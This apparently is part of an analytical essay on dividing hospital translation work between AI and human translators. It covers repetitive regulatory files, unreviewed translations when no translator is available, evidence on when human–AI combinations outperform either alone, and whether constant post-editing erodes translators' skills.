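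**A repetitive regulatory file** may run to hundreds of pages and repeat the same sentences about storage and side effects dozens of times. It is best to apply the time condition to each sentence. An exact repeat takes almost no time if a translator has already approved the stored version. A near match needs a careful comparison, and a new sentence needs a translation. Human Science recommends a similar division, with AI handling standard sentences and translators concentrating on the difficult ones.

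The Belgian and Welocalize studies are fairly good evidence for reusing stored translations and checking near matches carefully. Applying this evidence to regulatory files assumes that they behave like the texts in those studies, which is a judgement. Repetition also makes each decision matter more. If a translator approves a wrong storage temperature, the software will copy it into every matching sentence, although correcting it everywhere is just as easy once someone notices.

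### When no translator is available

The argument from access is that patients who can't get a reviewed translation are better off with an unreviewed one than with none. Brewster and colleagues point out that hospitals often provide discharge instructions only in English, and that human translation can be costly and take several days. Emerson (2026), in the *Irish Times* opinion column *Lost in translation*, welcomes AI translation and argues that if it can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places.

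The argument for giving patients an unreviewed machine translation is strong when the alternative is a sheet in English. Patients may guess at what the English means, ask a child to read it, or photograph it with a translation app. Those who use an app still get an unreviewed machine translation, but they choose the tool, and the hospital loses the chance to warn them about errors or keep a copy.

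But patients know they can't read an English sheet, which is one advantage it has over a bad translation. Someone who receives "Tome ibuprofeno para el dolor" on hospital paper has no reason to ask a question. Emerson's comparison also works better for conversation than for documents. A nurse in an emergency department can ask the patient to repeat an instruction and correct a misunderstanding at once, whereas the sender of a letter can't.

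An unreviewed translation is easiest to defend when the text is urgent, an error would do limited harm and the reader can check with someone. Brewster and colleagues suggest that full automation may be acceptable for some low-risk, non-clinical tasks, such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages in which the software has met rigorous standards. This restriction excludes many of the patients for whom access to translation is the strongest argument for automation.

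Where translators are scarce, there are usually still some available. Suppose a hospital has 40 patients who each need an information sheet in Somali, and one translator with seven hours. Translating a sheet from scratch takes 21 minutes, so the translator can finish 20, and the other 20 patients get nothing. If thoroughly reviewing an AI translation takes 11.2 minutes, the same translator can review 37. AI-led work could then be the better choice even if each reviewed sheet were slightly worse than a human translation. The hospital would have to weigh the small loss in quality against 17 more patients receiving a sheet they can read.

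The case for this weakens if the shortage is permanent because the hospital never tries to hire a second translator. An emergency measure can then become the normal service for speakers of some languages, while Spanish speakers still get reviewed texts.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

When an AI system works better than a person, adding the person can make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as classifying images and making diagnoses.

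Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The table gives this second difference as Hedges' g, which measures a gap in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
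| The task was to choose between options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create content | +0.19, which could be chance |

One experiment used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81%, and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

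If this holds for translation, a strong reviewer would improve a draft and a weak one might damage it. Studies of post-editing fit the first part, since professionals removed most of the major errors from drafts by models from 2024 or earlier. Weak reviewers may now damage a current model's translations into Spanish, particularly if they are bilingual employees without training.

Marmonier and colleagues found a similar pattern when models edited human translations instead. All four Qwen systems raised the average automatic score of the Chinese translations and lowered that of the German ones, which had started higher. Scores are hard to compare across languages, but both human and model editors have less to improve in a draft that is already good.

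The meta-analysis is not a reliable guide to how hospitals should divide translation work today. About 85% of its results came from tasks with a fixed set of answers, and almost all its experiments predate the widespread use of language models. Post-editing is also hard to classify. The reviewer of a good draft mostly decides whether to leave each sentence alone, which resembles the fixed-answer tasks, where combinations of humans and AI did badly. A translator who writes the text and uses a model for help is creating content, and combinations did better on tasks of that kind. This comparison would favour the human-led mode, but it is loose, and the gain for creative tasks was uncertain.

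Later work makes the general finding look less discouraging. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants learned the right answer after each case in only ten of them. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Human–AI combinations scored 0.12 above the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got feedback, and 0.17 below when they didn't. Where the AI also explained its answers, the figures were 0.30 above and 0.31 below. These differences are tentative, because no experiment varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same.

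Translation reviewers probably get little feedback of this kind. A patient who takes the wrong dose may never learn that a mistranslation was the cause, and the reviewer is even less likely to find out. Hospitals that plant errors to measure the catch rate could also train reviewers by showing them afterwards which errors they missed. Berger and colleagues warn that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable, so prompt results would be more useful than an annual report.

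Combining people and AI can also work well when they reach their answers separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone, because they made different errors that tended to cancel out.

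A post-editor has already read the model's answer and so can't judge independently. A translator who writes a draft before consulting the model comes closer to the conditions of that study. If the translator writes "5 mg" and the model separately produces "2 mg", the translator knows where to look for an error. Unlike diagnoses, two translations can't be combined by a vote. They will differ harmlessly in almost every sentence, so someone has to find the differences that matter.

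### Whether constant review erodes skill

Bainbridge's warning that automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it may apply to translators who only review. If they gradually get worse at reviewing, they will miss more of the errors that the AI-led mode relies on them to catch. Rajpal makes this argument about freelancers in *From Producing to Validating* (2026), using post-editing as the main precedent. Time once spent writing now goes into correcting a machine's errors, and clients pay less for that work because they think it is easy. Rajpal expects the losses to compound because better models will eventually take over the correcting too, leaving workers without their old skill or a new one.

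Rajpal's position paper did not measure anyone's skill, and the evidence from translators is mostly about how they feel. Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators, nearly all of them Chinese, and analysed survey answers from 268 who used generative AI. About 63% of those interviewed said AI had barely affected their professional identity. Another 24% described some erosion, including fewer chances to use their skills. Experienced translators in this group worried that relying on AI too much would hold back their development.

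Some beginners, by contrast, valued AI as a learning aid. In the survey, translators who knew more about generative AI were less dissatisfied with its effect on their jobs. The statistical model explained only about 4% of the variation in answers about recognition, which included whether AI reduced the use of skills. How much translators use AI therefore poorly predicts whether they feel their skills are going to waste. Mao and Zheng did not test whether translators missed more errors, which is a separate question from whether they feel underused.

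A little evidence suggests that translating builds the reading skills reviewers need. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, followed trainees through a two-year programme. The results suggest that extensive translation may improve these skills, though not knowledge of grammar. They don't show that experienced translators lose the skills when they stop translating.

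Researchers have measured skill loss more directly in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. Before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without the software fell to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

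A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. The difference could be due to chance, but a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, is also within the margin of error.

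Neither study is conclusive for translators. Doctors who use the software still examine the whole bowel themselves, like a translator in the human-led mode, who still reads the source and writes the text. A full-time post-editor stops writing altogether, so disuse could have a greater effect.

Hospitals could also run short of good reviewers even if current reviewers keep their skills. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of translators leaving the industry and claims of a talent shortage in subtitling, where poorly paid post-editing is common. If fewer people train as translators because most of the work is correction, hospitals will eventually have fewer experienced reviewers.

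The risk is a reason to consider a translator's whole workload when choosing a mode for each text. The people who review Spanish discharge sheets could also translate the consent forms and mental-health leaflets, giving them regular practice at writing without slowing the urgent work. Nobody has measured how much practice is enough. A hospital could watch for a decline by planting errors in the texts its reviewers check every few months and comparing how many are caught by those who also translate and those who only review.
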